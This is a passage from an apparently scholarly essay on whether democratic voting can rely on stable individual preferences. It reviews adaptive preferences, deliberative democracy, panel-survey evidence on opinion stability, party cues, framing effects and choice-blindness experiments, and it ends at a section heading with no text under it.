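Defenders of the preference model can reasonably answer that most decisions change people less than this. If a refusal lowered the parent's value only to +36, and building raised the night worker's only to −5, the totals would be +1 after a refusal and +15 after building. Both totals favour the park, so the council could satisfy preferences without deciding which set to count. The problem arises only when the change is large enough to reverse the total, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

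### Von Weizsäcker's measuring rod

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, compares preferences that depend on the economy to a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it measures. Arrow had noticed the same difficulty in comparing voting methods. Von Weizsäcker thinks economists kept assuming fixed preferences because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what individuals want instead of what some authority considers good for them. He thinks this is possible even when preferences change, provided they change in a particular direction.

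People tend to value a situation more highly, relative to the alternatives, when they are already in it. If a researcher gives mugs to half of a class at random, the owners ask more to sell a mug than the other students will pay for one. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences adaptive, but he uses the word more broadly than Elster does, to cover fondness for what one has as well as scorn for what one can't get. He also calls them preference conservatism, which is less confusing.

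The exact definition uses q(x), the preferences that a person settles into after living with situation x for a long time. Preferences are conservative if the following holds for any two situations x and y:

if she prefers y to x with preferences q(x), she also prefers y to x with preferences q(y)

If people who are used to their present situation would welcome a change, they will still be glad of it once they are used to the new one.

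Suppose that a person goes through several changes and prefers each new situation to the last, judging by her preferences at the time. Within his model, von Weizsäcker proves that such series never lead back to their starting point if and only if her preferences are conservative. He illustrates non-conservative preferences with a man who sells his piano for 500 euros, then misses it so much that he values it at 700 and buys it back for that amount. If someone then gives him 200 euros, he has the same piano and money as at the start, although he welcomed every step.

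Because conservative preferences rule out such circles, von Weizsäcker can call one situation better than another if a person could get from the second to the first by steps he welcomes, even if he would refuse to go there in one jump. The night worker would vote against the park today, but he might welcome a single bench under a tree. After a few weeks of breakfasts there, he might welcome some flower beds, and eventually the whole park. By this standard, the park would then be better for him than no park, even though he began by opposing it.

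This repair is ingenious, but it doesn't establish whether the steps serve a person's interests. Someone who goes from one cigarette a day to forty, wanting each increase when it comes and never wishing to go back, has improved his situation by this standard, even though the smoking damages his health. The theorem also covers only one person's choices, so it doesn't settle disagreements between people. The van owner, for example, may object to the bench, the flower beds and everything after them.

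For public projects, von Weizsäcker proposes a simpler test. A project passes if it is worth doing by people's preferences beforehand and they also think afterwards that it was worth doing. The park passes, at +5 before and +30 after, and he has found fairly general conditions under which other projects pass too. But the test applies only to projects that people already want. If the park were worth −30 to the van owner, the total would be −5 before and +20 after, and the council would never build it, though the street would have been glad to have it.

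Von Weizsäcker acknowledges this bias towards the status quo and thinks it explains a good deal of politics. In his account, British, German and Swiss voters all complain about their own health system, but large majorities in each country would refuse to swap it for either of the others. He cites no surveys, and voters may instead have a fixed and sensible dislike of upheaval. He concludes that a society needs markets to make progress, because an inventor can sell a product that a majority would have rejected, and people may then come to like it. But they would then be judging the change by preferences it had produced, as the street's residents did with the finished park.

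### Setting some preferences aside

If people's preferences may be defective, a government might correct them or refuse to count them. Elster says social choice theorists could reply that the only alternative to counting preferences as they are is censorship or paternalism, and that ambitious people would misuse any institution with the power to remove bad preferences.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein answers that a government can't avoid influencing preferences. In "Preferences and Politics" (1991) he argues that what people want depends partly on the law, including its rules about who owns what. If the law gives the van owner a right to the plot, he may ask 30 dollars to give it up, although he would have paid only 12 to get it. The park's total value is −5 if his loss is counted as 30 dollars and +13 if it is counted as 12. A council that claims only to respect his preference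 has already influenced it by deciding who owns the plot.

Sunstein describes three kinds of case in which a democracy may act against the preferences people show as consumers. Citizens may vote for serious television that they seldom watch, because they want their country to have it. They may have habits, such as smoking, that they would rather be without. Or they may have adjusted to unjust limits on their opportunities. With television, the government is only doing what voters asked for, and a smoker who wants to quit shares the government's aim. The third case, which includes the parent who has given up on parks, is harder. If officials build a park because they believe she would value it at +40 in better circumstances, they are acting on a preference she no longer has, and she may tell them that she has changed her mind.

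There is sometimes a way to find out. Elster suggests in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that a person who has learned from experience will usually keep the new preference when the old options return, while one who has merely adapted will tend to go back to the old preference. If the council announced that it had found the money for a park, and the parent's value rose to +40 again, the council would have good reason to think that her +10 was sour grapes. This works only if the council can bring the option back, and even then some people may have given up so completely that the old wish never returns.

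Other preferences seem objectionable because of what they are for. In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (2010) points out that utilitarians who look only at satisfaction can't distinguish a sadist's pleasure from a starving person's relief at being fed. He proposes filtering out some preferences before counting the rest, and Elster reports that Goodin wants people to do this by censoring themselves. Suppose 15 of the van owner's 20 dollars reflect the trouble of parking elsewhere, and 5 reflect his annoyance at seeing the parent's children happy. Leaving out the spite raises the park's total value from +5 to +10. Nobody else can see this division on his ballot, so he has to do the filtering himself, and he may not want to. Laundering can't help the parent either, because it can't restore a preference that has disappeared.

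Anyone who sets preferences aside also needs to know which ones are defective. Elster judges this by autonomy, which depends on how a preference was formed. He admits that he can't define autonomy, and says only that irrelevant causes must not have shaped the preference, which he calls "a singularly unhelpful explanation". His examples of such causes are adapting to what is possible, copying other people or trying to differ from them, and being obsessed with novelty or afraid of it. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes a thin theory of rationality, which requires only that preferences be consistent, from a broad one, which requires them to be reasonable. The fox's preferences are consistent, so they are defective only under the broad theory. Mongin complains that Elster tries to reach the broad theory's conclusions while departing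 as little as possible from the thin one.

The gap matters in politics because any losing party can claim that the winners' supporters were deceived or have learned to expect too little. A government that could discount votes for these reasons would probably start with its opponents' votes. James Mill was sure that fathers and husbands could speak for women's interests, which shows how people with power can misjudge what people without it want. An equal vote has the great advantage that no official has to approve a voter's preferences before counting them.

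### Reasoned agreement

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas hoped that citizens could change one another's preferences by argument, without an authority rejecting anyone's preferences. Elster gives a deliberately simplified version of this idea with two premises. In a public debate about what everyone should do, people can't argue for a policy just because it is good for them, so they have to appeal to the common good. And people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it. If both premises are true, discussion will replace selfish wants with ones that everybody can share, and there may be no need to add up preferences. Discussion would also remove the reason to misreport preferences, and it could protect future generations, who have no vote.

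The American philosopher Joshua Cohen developed a version of the theory in "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989). In his ideal procedure, free and equal citizens defend proposals with reasons that the others could accept, and a decision is legitimate if they could agree to it on that basis. This gives the street a way to judge the reasons for a decision, which preference satisfaction did not. The parent can say that the children have nowhere safe to play, and the night worker can say that he needs to sleep during the day. But nobody could expect the parent to accept, as a reason for refusing the park, that she will stop wanting it once it is refused.

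Some changes of mind are easy to assess. Landwehr's *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation* describes a person who wants a long life and therefore a healthy diet, food rich in vitamins and, finally, fresh vegetables. If she learns that frozen vegetables contain more vitamins, she will switch to them, and her wish for a long life explains why the switch is an improvement. Similarly, the night worker may oppose the park only because he thinks it will have floodlights, and a neighbour can correct him. But Landwehr warns that if discussion could change every preference, even the most basic, no independent standard would remain for judging its results. The more basic the preferences a speaker can change, the harder it is for listeners to discover that he has misled them.

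### Why discussion cannot replace the vote

Elster largely sympathizes with Habermas but raises several objections, the most decisive of which is lack of time. People may disagree about ultimate values however long they talk, and their time is always limited, especially when the question is important. If they still disagree when a decision is due, they need a rule for combining their views. He concludes that changing preferences through discussion can supplement adding them up but can never replace it. Cohen accepts this, since his ideal procedure ends in a vote if the participants can't agree. Discussion may improve the preferences people bring to a vote, but the voting rule's problems, such as cycles and the neglect of intensity, can still arise.

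Elster's other objections are that discussion may make the result worse. One concerns who takes part. If the street holds its meeting at noon, the night worker will be asleep, and the parent may have to bring two small children. A society that expects much discussion from its citizens will hear mostly from people with time and confidence, who already tend to be privileged. Some will also come because they enjoy power. Requiring everyone to attend would be fairer, but it would bring back the paternalism that discussion was supposed to avoid.

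Another danger is conformity. A secret ballot protects people who only pretend to agree with the majority, but it doesn't help if seeing which way the majority is going changes what they want. A unanimous meeting may consist entirely of people who would each have dissented if someone else had done so first. Elster would have more confidence in a decision that a minority voted against than in a unanimous one. The same worry applies to the hope that people who talk about the common good will come to care about it. If they change their wants merely to relieve the discomfort of saying one thing and wanting another, they are doing roughly what the fox did when he decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Elster says defenders of discussion must instead rely on the power of reason to break down prejudice, which is a much bolder assumption.

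Public-spirited language may not even remove selfishness. Most policies that help everyone help some people more, and those people can easily come to believe a theory on which only their favourite policy works. Elster's example is the economic theory behind the early Reagan administration. He does not accuse its supporters of lying. Social scientists disagree so much about how an economy works that people can sincerely choose the theory that benefits them most.

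A little discussion can also do more harm than none if it makes only some people public-spirited. In Wolff's imaginary electorate, option A won only when its beneficiaries voted in their own interest while everyone else voted for the common good. None of this shows that discussion usually fails. Elster himself says that much depends on how people organise it, and researchers have since tested this in deliberation trials.

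### Voting as judgement

If a vote has to follow the discussion, voters still need to know what to report. In *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit argue that voters should report their judgement of what is best for everyone, and that they can't be relied on to report their preferences anyway. They imagine a middle-class American choosing between George Bush and Michael Dukakis in 1988, who would be $12,000 better off under Bush. Even on a generous estimate, his vote has only a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, so voting for Bush is worth about a dollar to him. If his friends admire people who care about the poor, being able to tell them honestly that he voted for Dukakis may easily be worth more.

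Brennan and Pettit want to put this wish for approval to good use by making votes partly visible. Voters might walk to one booth for candidate A and another for candidate B, so that friends could see their choice, though nobody would keep a record. A voter who might have to defend her choice would then have a motive to make one she could defend. Brennan and Pettit do not expect everyone to agree, so their proposal still needs a majority vote at the end, unlike Habermas's theory as Elster presents it.

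If voting is open, people may vote to please their friends. Brennan and Pettit answer that in a varied society most people belong to several social groups with different opinions, and that friends soon notice when someone is only trying to please them. This is plausible for a person whose family, colleagues and neighbours disagree about politics, but in a town where they all support the same party, open voting would encourage the conformity that worries Elster.

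They also cite research by Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet, who found that Americans respond more to the national economy than to their own finances when they vote. This suggests that many people already vote on their judgement, even in secret. But a selfish voter might do the same, because national figures are better evidence of a government's competence than one person's pay.

Treating votes as judgements does prevent a decision from being justified by the preferences it creates. A judgement can be mistaken, so the night worker's new fondness for the park does not make it true that building it was best for the street. But politicians can manufacture judgements as well as preferences, and the voter still has to decide what is good for her neighbours. To judge whether the park would be best for everyone, she must choose between the parent's original +40 and the +10 that remained after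 years of refusals, or form her own view of what would make the parent's life go better.

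## Surveys and election records: do voters hold stable preferences?

To study how often politics changes what people want, researchers use panels, which are surveys that interview the same people more than once. A single opinion poll can't show change, and even two separate polls can miss it. If a poll of 1,000 people finds 500 in favour of a policy and 500 against, and another poll two years later finds the same, perhaps nobody has changed their mind, or perhaps all 1,000 have swapped sides. Researchers usually measure stability by the correlation between two sets of answers from a panel, which is 1 if the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't help predict them.

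Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that if a voter's answers differ between two interviews, those interviews alone can't show whether she changed her mind or her answers fluctuated randomly. A third interview helps because, if she gradually moved from one view to another, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does, while if her answers only fluctuate, both should predict it equally well.

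### Converse's panel

The American political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel that answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. Converse had no similar panel of politicians, but judged from their voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times. Voters' loyalty to a party was much more stable than their opinions on any policy, which is odd if they support parties in order to get policies.

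People's answers in 1956 also predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their 1958 answers did. Converse explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Suppose 300 people in 1,000 always give the same answer and the other 700 flip a coin each time. In any two interviews, the 300 and about half of the coin-flippers, or about 650 people, will give the same answer twice. The 350 or so who switch must all be coin-flippers, so their second answer should not predict their third.

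Converse tested this prediction on a question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. He chose it because it was remote from most people's lives and little had happened in those years to change a considered opinion. The model predicted a correlation between the second and third interviews of 0 for people who had switched sides and 0.47 for those who hadn't. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

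Converse concluded that much of the electorate had no meaningful opinion even on questions that politicians had fought over for years. But he thought people did have opinions on some things. One man might care about racial discrimination while his neighbour cared about foreign aid, and Converse called the people with a real opinion on a question its "issue public". None of the eight issue publics he mapped included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for private enterprise included less than a fifth. When people had brought up a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview, their answers on it were substantially more stable, and began to approach the stability of party loyalty.

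This conclusion challenges the preference model's first claim, that each voter has a preference before the vote. A referendum would count the coin-flippers' votes too. If they vote at random, their votes will roughly cancel out and the people with opinions will decide the result. But if the 300 people with opinions divide 180 to 120 in favour of a proposal, and a slogan leads 55 percent of the other 700 to vote against it, the proposal loses by 10 votes.

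### Vague questions and noisy answers

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed voters' inconsistent answers to vague questions rather than unstable opinions. Someone with a steady view may answer a vague question differently on different days because she has to guess what it means and which answer comes closest to her view. Achen treated each answer as a steady opinion plus a random error, and estimated that these errors accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data. He also found that the errors were about the same size across different kinds of voters, as one would expect if the questions were at fault.

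Achen's model also explains why the 1956 answers were as good a guide to the 1960 answers as those from 1958, since a new error at each interview has the same effect as a new coin flip. Converse had considered a similar explanation, in which the unstable respondents understood the question but felt torn. He admitted that this could fit his figures for private enterprise, but he found it absurd that the question would leave many people perfectly balanced and hardly anyone leaning slightly to one side.

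Researchers can reduce random error by averaging answers to several questions on the same subject. If a voter's support for government help with living costs is steadily 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but each of her answers is a few points too high or too low, the errors will tend to cancel out and the average will be close to 6.

| Interview | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
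| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Two years later | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

She seems to have crossed the middle of the scale on three of the four questions, but her average has not moved. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, applied this method to American panel surveys, in one case combining 25 questions on economic policy. The averages were much more stable than answers to single questions, and they concluded that most people hold stable opinions on broad areas of policy.

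However, averaging removes randomness whatever its source, so it can hide people who have no opinion. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 people, half of the 300 with fixed opinions always take one side and half always take the other. The correlation between two interviews is 0.3 for a single question. It rises to 0.63 for an average of four questions and 0.91 for an average of 25, although 700 people are still answering at random. With more questions, the averages of those 700 bunch together near the middle of the scale, and the correlation increasingly reflects the 300. A high correlation for a whole sample therefore doesn't show that most people in it have stable opinions.

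### Knowing where the parties stand

A better test is to average people's answers and then compare different groups. If vague questions cause the instability, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. Earlier researchers compared people with high and low general political knowledge and found mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, used a more specific measure, whether people could say which candidate or party stood further to the left on the issue in question.

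In an American panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976, researchers averaged each person's answers on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. Among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues in both interviews, the correlation between the 1972 and 1976 averages was 0.88. Among those who failed on all four, it was 0.36. The first group made up 8 percent of the sample and the second 35 percent. Asking more questions did little to make answers more stable among people who could not place the candidates, so vague wording was probably not the main reason their answers changed.

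Freeder and colleagues found the same difference within individuals, which counts against the objection that people who know the parties' positions simply pay more attention to surveys. A person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of issues where she knew the parties' positions than of issues where she didn't. On most issues, however, her opinion still tended to fluctuate if she knew the parties' positions but disagreed with her own party. The exceptions were mostly issues that people can understand without much study, such as abortion, the legalisation of marijuana and busing children to desegregate schools.

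By one estimate, 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. A looser standard, which includes people who disagree with their party, raises the range to 25 to 50 percent. By that same standard, the British figure fell from about 60 percent in the mid-1990s to about 40 percent by the end of the decade, as the parties moved closer together. These figures depend on where one draws the line between stable and unstable views, but the contrast between the groups doesn't.

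Other evidence suggests that voters' preferences are more stable. Freeze and Montgomery (2016), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, analysed panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a statistical model that separates opinions from measurement error. They found stable preferences in all three periods, among both more and less sophisticated people. However, a general measure of sophistication can miss the difference that knowing the parties' positions makes. According to a research summary published by Michigan State University in 2023, people who identified with an ideology had more stable positions in both the Netherlands and the United States, while strong party identification predicted stability only in the Netherlands.

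People whose answers change may still have real concerns about the question. Zaller and Feldman argue that people hold conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever comes to mind. The night worker might think about his sleep in one interview and his breakfasts outdoors in the next. Both concerns are real, and a planner would want to know about them, but the worker may have no settled preference for or against the park that a ballot could record.

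### Choosing politicians for their policies, or policies for their politicians

People may take an opinion from their party and keep it, so a stable opinion is not necessarily a fixed preference. Freeder and colleagues leave open whether people choose a party for its policies or adopt the policies of a party they already support. Gabriel Lenz, one of Freeder's co-authors, had studied this question in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using panel surveys that recorded people's opinions before an issue became prominent. Suppose a voter likes a candidate and then learns that she disagrees with him about pensions. She should become less likely to vote for him if she chooses politicians for their policies, but she should change her mind about pensions if she follows politicians she already likes.

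One of Lenz's cases is the American presidential election of 2000, in which George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security (public pension) contributions in the stock market and Al Gore opposed it. During the campaign, people's opinions of the plan came to match their choice of candidate more closely. The panel survey, which reinterviewed the same people, showed that those who learned where the candidates stood mostly adopted the position of the one they already preferred. A pollster who interviewed different people each month might have concluded instead that voters were choosing a candidate because of the plan. Across his cases, Lenz found little sign that voters changed candidates over policy, though they did respond to how well the economy was doing.

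This evidence is more convincing than a single poll, but the measurement problem affects it too. If a survey measures earlier opinions badly, its results will predict later changes of vote badly, even if the opinions influenced those changes. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman, in "Changing Sides or Changing Minds?" (2006), also found that voters do sometimes change party over an issue, if they know that the parties disagree on it and consider it important. People who knew of the disagreement but cared less about the issue tended to change their opinion to match their party.

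Abortion is a good place to look for preferences that don't depend on party. According to Poli Sci Data, a panel study of 130,000 observations compares how long Americans' abortion attitudes and personality traits last, and checks whether people's reasons fit their positions. Personality is a useful benchmark because nobody thinks political campaigns change it. Even a durable opinion could have come from a party, so researchers would still need to know whether the opinion or the party attachment came first.

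Christopher Achen had defended voters in 1975, but he was much more pessimistic about them in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), written with Larry Bartels. They reject the "folk theory" of democracy, in which citizens have policy preferences and elect leaders to carry them out. They argue that most people support a party because of the social groups they belong to, and then take many of their opinions from the party. This is close to Schumpeter's manufactured will, except that Achen and Bartels attribute to group loyalties much of the influence he attributed to propaganda.

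Achen and Bartels also doubt that voters can judge a government by its results, which James Mill's theory required them to do. Their most famous example is the fatal shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916. They estimate that the attacks cost President Woodrow Wilson about three percentage points in the beach counties that November, although he could hardly have prevented them. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks and presidential elections from 1872 to 2012 and found little systematic evidence that the attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels defended their estimate, but one disputed case is weak evidence for a general claim about voters' competence.

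Fowler later argued more broadly, in "Partisan Intoxication or Policy Voting?" (2020), that much of the evidence for blind party loyalty would look the same if people voted for the party whose policies they preferred. A woman who votes Democratic in ten elections may be loyal to the party or may agree with it every time. Panel surveys can rule out some explanations by showing which opinion came first, but something else may have caused both. If her workmates persuade her to join a union, she may start to like both the Democrats and a higher minimum wage, and whichever the interviewer records first will look like the cause of the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning party cues at random in an experiment, or by finding real-life circumstances that assign them almost as arbitrarily.

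### Does casting a vote change what people think?

*Sticking with Your Vote* (Mullainathan and Washington, 2009) used voters' dates of birth, which are arbitrary, to test whether voting changes people's opinions. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs cognitive dissonance, and people can relieve it by changing the beliefs. Someone who voted for a president without much enthusiasm might later decide that he was a good choice. Comparing voters with non-voters would not show this, because people with strong opinions are more likely to vote in the first place.

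Washington and Mullainathan compared people who had been just old enough to vote in a presidential election with people who had been just too young, such as 20-year-olds and 19-year-olds two years after the election. Opinions of the president were two to three times more polarized among those who had been eligible. They also found that opinions were more polarized about senators elected in presidential years, when more people vote, than about senators elected in other years, though this effect was smaller.

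If this is right, an election changes some of the preferences counted in the next one. But the design measures the effect of being eligible to vote, and many eligible young people do not vote. Those who are eligible may also follow the campaign more closely or receive more attention from the parties, which could strengthen their opinions even if they never vote. The older group has also had two more years to form political views, which is a substantial difference at that age.

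Elinder (2009), in *Correcting Mistakes*, repeated the voting-age comparison for Sweden and the United States and found no effect on various political attitudes. He measured attitudes just before an election, when they are most closely related to how people will vote. The earlier result might still hold for opinions in the middle of a president's term. But if the effect is gone by the next election, it can't have much influence on the result.

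In "Does Choice Bring Loyalty?" (2014), Elias Dinas studied a panel of Americans who had been in their last year of high school in 1965. The voting age was 21, so some of them could vote in the 1968 election while classmates only a few months younger could not. Voting for a party seemed to strengthen their attachment to it. The much smaller age difference makes his comparison easier to trust, but attachment to a party is not the same as an opinion of a president or a policy. All three studies also concern people who have only recently become able to vote, when their loyalties are still forming. Voting may have much less effect on someone who has supported the same party for thirty years.

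## Experiments: do the wording, the cue and the ballot change the answer?

Experimenters avoid the doubts about cause and effect that panel surveys leave by randomly choosing who sees which version of a question, letter or ballot. If the groups then give different answers on average, the version they saw probably caused the difference.

The difference may still be hard to interpret. Suppose the night worker votes against "a playground" but for "a garden", though both names describe the same park. He may have had a settled ranking and reported it badly in one of the votes. Or he may have had no ranking and formed one from whatever the name brought to mind. The word "garden" may also have changed what he wants, in which case he will still favour the park a month later, whatever it is called. Researchers can learn more by asking him again. Random slips should go in both directions and become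 rarer when he takes more care, whereas a preference he formed on the spot should change back when the old wording returns.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The preference model assumes that a person's ranking doesn't depend on how someone asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

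- a safe bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

Each bet is worth about $3.95 on average. Students chose which bet in each pair they preferred to play, and later priced each bet separately. Someone who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it, but many students who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the other one. The percentages in the table are shares of all the choices of that kind.

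| Bets | Students | Price they named | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| Real | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the poor odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. When people named buying prices instead of selling prices, the prices were much lower, which left less room to overprice the long shot, and this kind of reversal became less common.

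Simple carelessness would not produce so many more reversals in one direction than in the other. Students in the first experiment also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times but priced the long shot higher each time (at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 each time for the safe bet). He said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

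The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, hoping to show that it had no bearing on economics. They thought people would be more consistent when playing for real money. But those who chose the safe bet reversed 70 percent of the time when playing for money and 56 percent when not. The increase may not mean much, because people playing for money chose the safe bet less often, and the share of all pairs that were reversed was about the same in both groups.

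In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether these results mean that people have no ranking of the bets at all, by adding a sum of money to the choices. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The researchers then offer her $5 in place of either bet. If she takes the money both times, her choices are consistent and only the $6 price was wrong. If she prefers the long shot to the $5, but the $5 to the safe bet, her choices run in a circle. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular, and about two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

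Most reversals therefore fit a person who has a ranking and reports it badly when asked for a price. Later studies support a mixed explanation. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to the method of asking combined with some randomness in people's choices. Reversals become less common in experiments where people set prices in repeated auctions and can learn from their mistakes, but voters seldom get that kind of practice.

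This is awkward for voting rules that require people to report how much they care. Suppose a council can either build a small playground or apply for a grant for a large sports centre, with a one in three chance of success. Residents might vote for the playground and still write a larger sum for the sports centre on a Clarke tax form. The tax gives them no reason to lie, but they can still misjudge what an option is worth to them in dollars.

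### Framing

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording can reverse a choice even when the method of asking stays the same. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another had a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved no one. When they described the programmes by the number of lives saved, 72 percent of people chose the certain option, but only 22 percent chose it when they described the same option as 400 certain deaths and the other by its chances of death. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with about 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect roughly half as large.

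Voters usually hear more than one description of a policy, because each side has an interest in supplying its own. In an experiment published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman gave several hundred people problems of this kind. Some of them also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem in small groups before answering. The framing effect largely disappeared among people who had seen both wordings. It also shrank sharply in groups whose members had read different versions, but much less in groups whose members had all read the same one.

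Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had found a similar effect with a real political issue, campaign finance reform. People read an article that presented the reform either as a threat to free speech or as a way to limit special interests, and their opinions shifted accordingly. The effect disappeared when people talked with others who had read a different article. Even without such conversations, it was gone when the researchers asked again ten days later.

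An effect that disappears in ten days is not a lasting change of preference. It is harder to tell whether the article distorted people's reports of an existing view or gave them material for a new one. Opposite frames cancelling out is consistent with both explanations, because a person with no settled view would also give a more balanced answer after hearing both sides. For an election, how long the effect lasts may matter more than which explanation is right, since an advertisement shown on the last day of a campaign can change votes even if its effect lasts only a few hours.

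In Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's 2022 analysis of 138 political framing experiments, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. The disease problem is therefore a poor guide to how many votes a slogan can move.

### Who holds the position

Lenz's panels suggested that voters often follow the politicians they already like. To test this directly, Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, persuaded American state legislators to let the researchers vary their letters to constituents. The researchers first surveyed the constituents' opinions. In one study, some constituents then received a letter in which their legislator disagreed with them on an issue, while others received no letter. In a second study, some letters gave only a brief reason for the legislator's position, while others explained it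 at length.

Broockman and Butler found that the letters moved people towards their legislator's view, and that long explanations worked no better than short ones. Constituents who disagreed with a letter did not think less of the legislator. Only eight legislators took part, and they volunteered, so they may have been unusually confident of their constituents' goodwill. In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler predicted larger effects for presidents and members of Congress, whom voters know much better, but the experiment did not test this.

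The extra arguments made no difference, so these people were probably not weighing the legislator's reasons. They may still have been acting sensibly. A constituent who has never thought about a question but generally trusts her representative learns something from his support for a policy. She has a preference only because a politician gave her one, which is what worried Schumpeter, but she has not necessarily been fooled.

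Party loyalty is harder to study because most Republicans are also conservatives, and their leaders usually take conservative positions. Donald Trump, however, had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, such as the minimum wage. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could therefore truthfully tell some people that Trump supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one, while telling a third group nothing about him. Many Republicans, including self-described conservatives, followed the liberal cue, which they should have ignored if they cared mainly about conservative policy. Those who knew little about politics, identified strongly with the party or approved of Trump were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

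The result shows that many people's answers depend on who supports a policy. But Barber and Pope did not survey the respondents again weeks later to see whether the new opinions had lasted. Agreeing with Trump in a survey also has no consequences for respondents, so some may have been showing support for him without changing their minds about the minimum wage.

People given a party cue still respond to other information. In two experiments that John Bullock reported in 2011, people learned where the parties stood on a policy and read a modest description of it, and the description affected their attitudes at least as much as the cue did. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave about 4,500 American partisans arguments on 24 issues, sometimes with a cue that Trump or Joe Biden took the other side. The leader's position often had more influence than the arguments, but the arguments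 persuaded people about as well with the cue as without it. This fits voters who combine the information they have better than voters who simply obey their party. Most voters, however, see far more party labels than policy descriptions.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Psychologists at Lund University found that people will also adopt opinions they mistakenly believe they have already expressed. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues interviewed voters during a close Swedish general election between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Each voter said how she intended to vote and filled in a questionnaire on issues that divided the two sides. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to change some of her answers to favour the coalition she opposed, and asked her to explain them.

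Participants noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes. Many gave reasons for positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier, and 92 percent accepted an altered total score that placed them in the opposite camp. When the experimenter asked again about their voting intentions, 48 percent seemed open to changing coalition, compared with at most 10 percent in the established polls. The 48 percent has a margin of error of 9.2 points, which corresponds to a sample of little more than a hundred people. It also includes undecided people, some of them undecided from the start, so it is not the share who switched sides.

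An interviewee might go along with a false answer out of politeness or to avoid looking foolish. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested for this by asking the same questions again later in the session and once more a week later. The 140 participants in their first experiment corrected only about half of the altered answers. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. After a week, attitudes in both groups were still closer to the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

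This experiment gives the best evidence of the group that a change can outlast the interview. It also suggests that the change happens because people persuade themselves when they invent reasons for a position. Strandberg's doctoral thesis on the group's studies, *The malleability of political attitudes*, gives such invented reasoning an important role in the effect. But a week is a short time, and some participants may have remembered the false answer and tried to be consistent.

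In an independent test in Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political statements in the same way, both face to face and online. Many participants again accepted answers they had not given, but their voting intentions did not change. They were also less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion had apparently survived. Together the studies suggest that people can lose track of their position on a single issue while still knowing which side they support, much as Converse had found that party loyalty was more stable than opinions on policy.

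### The order of the names

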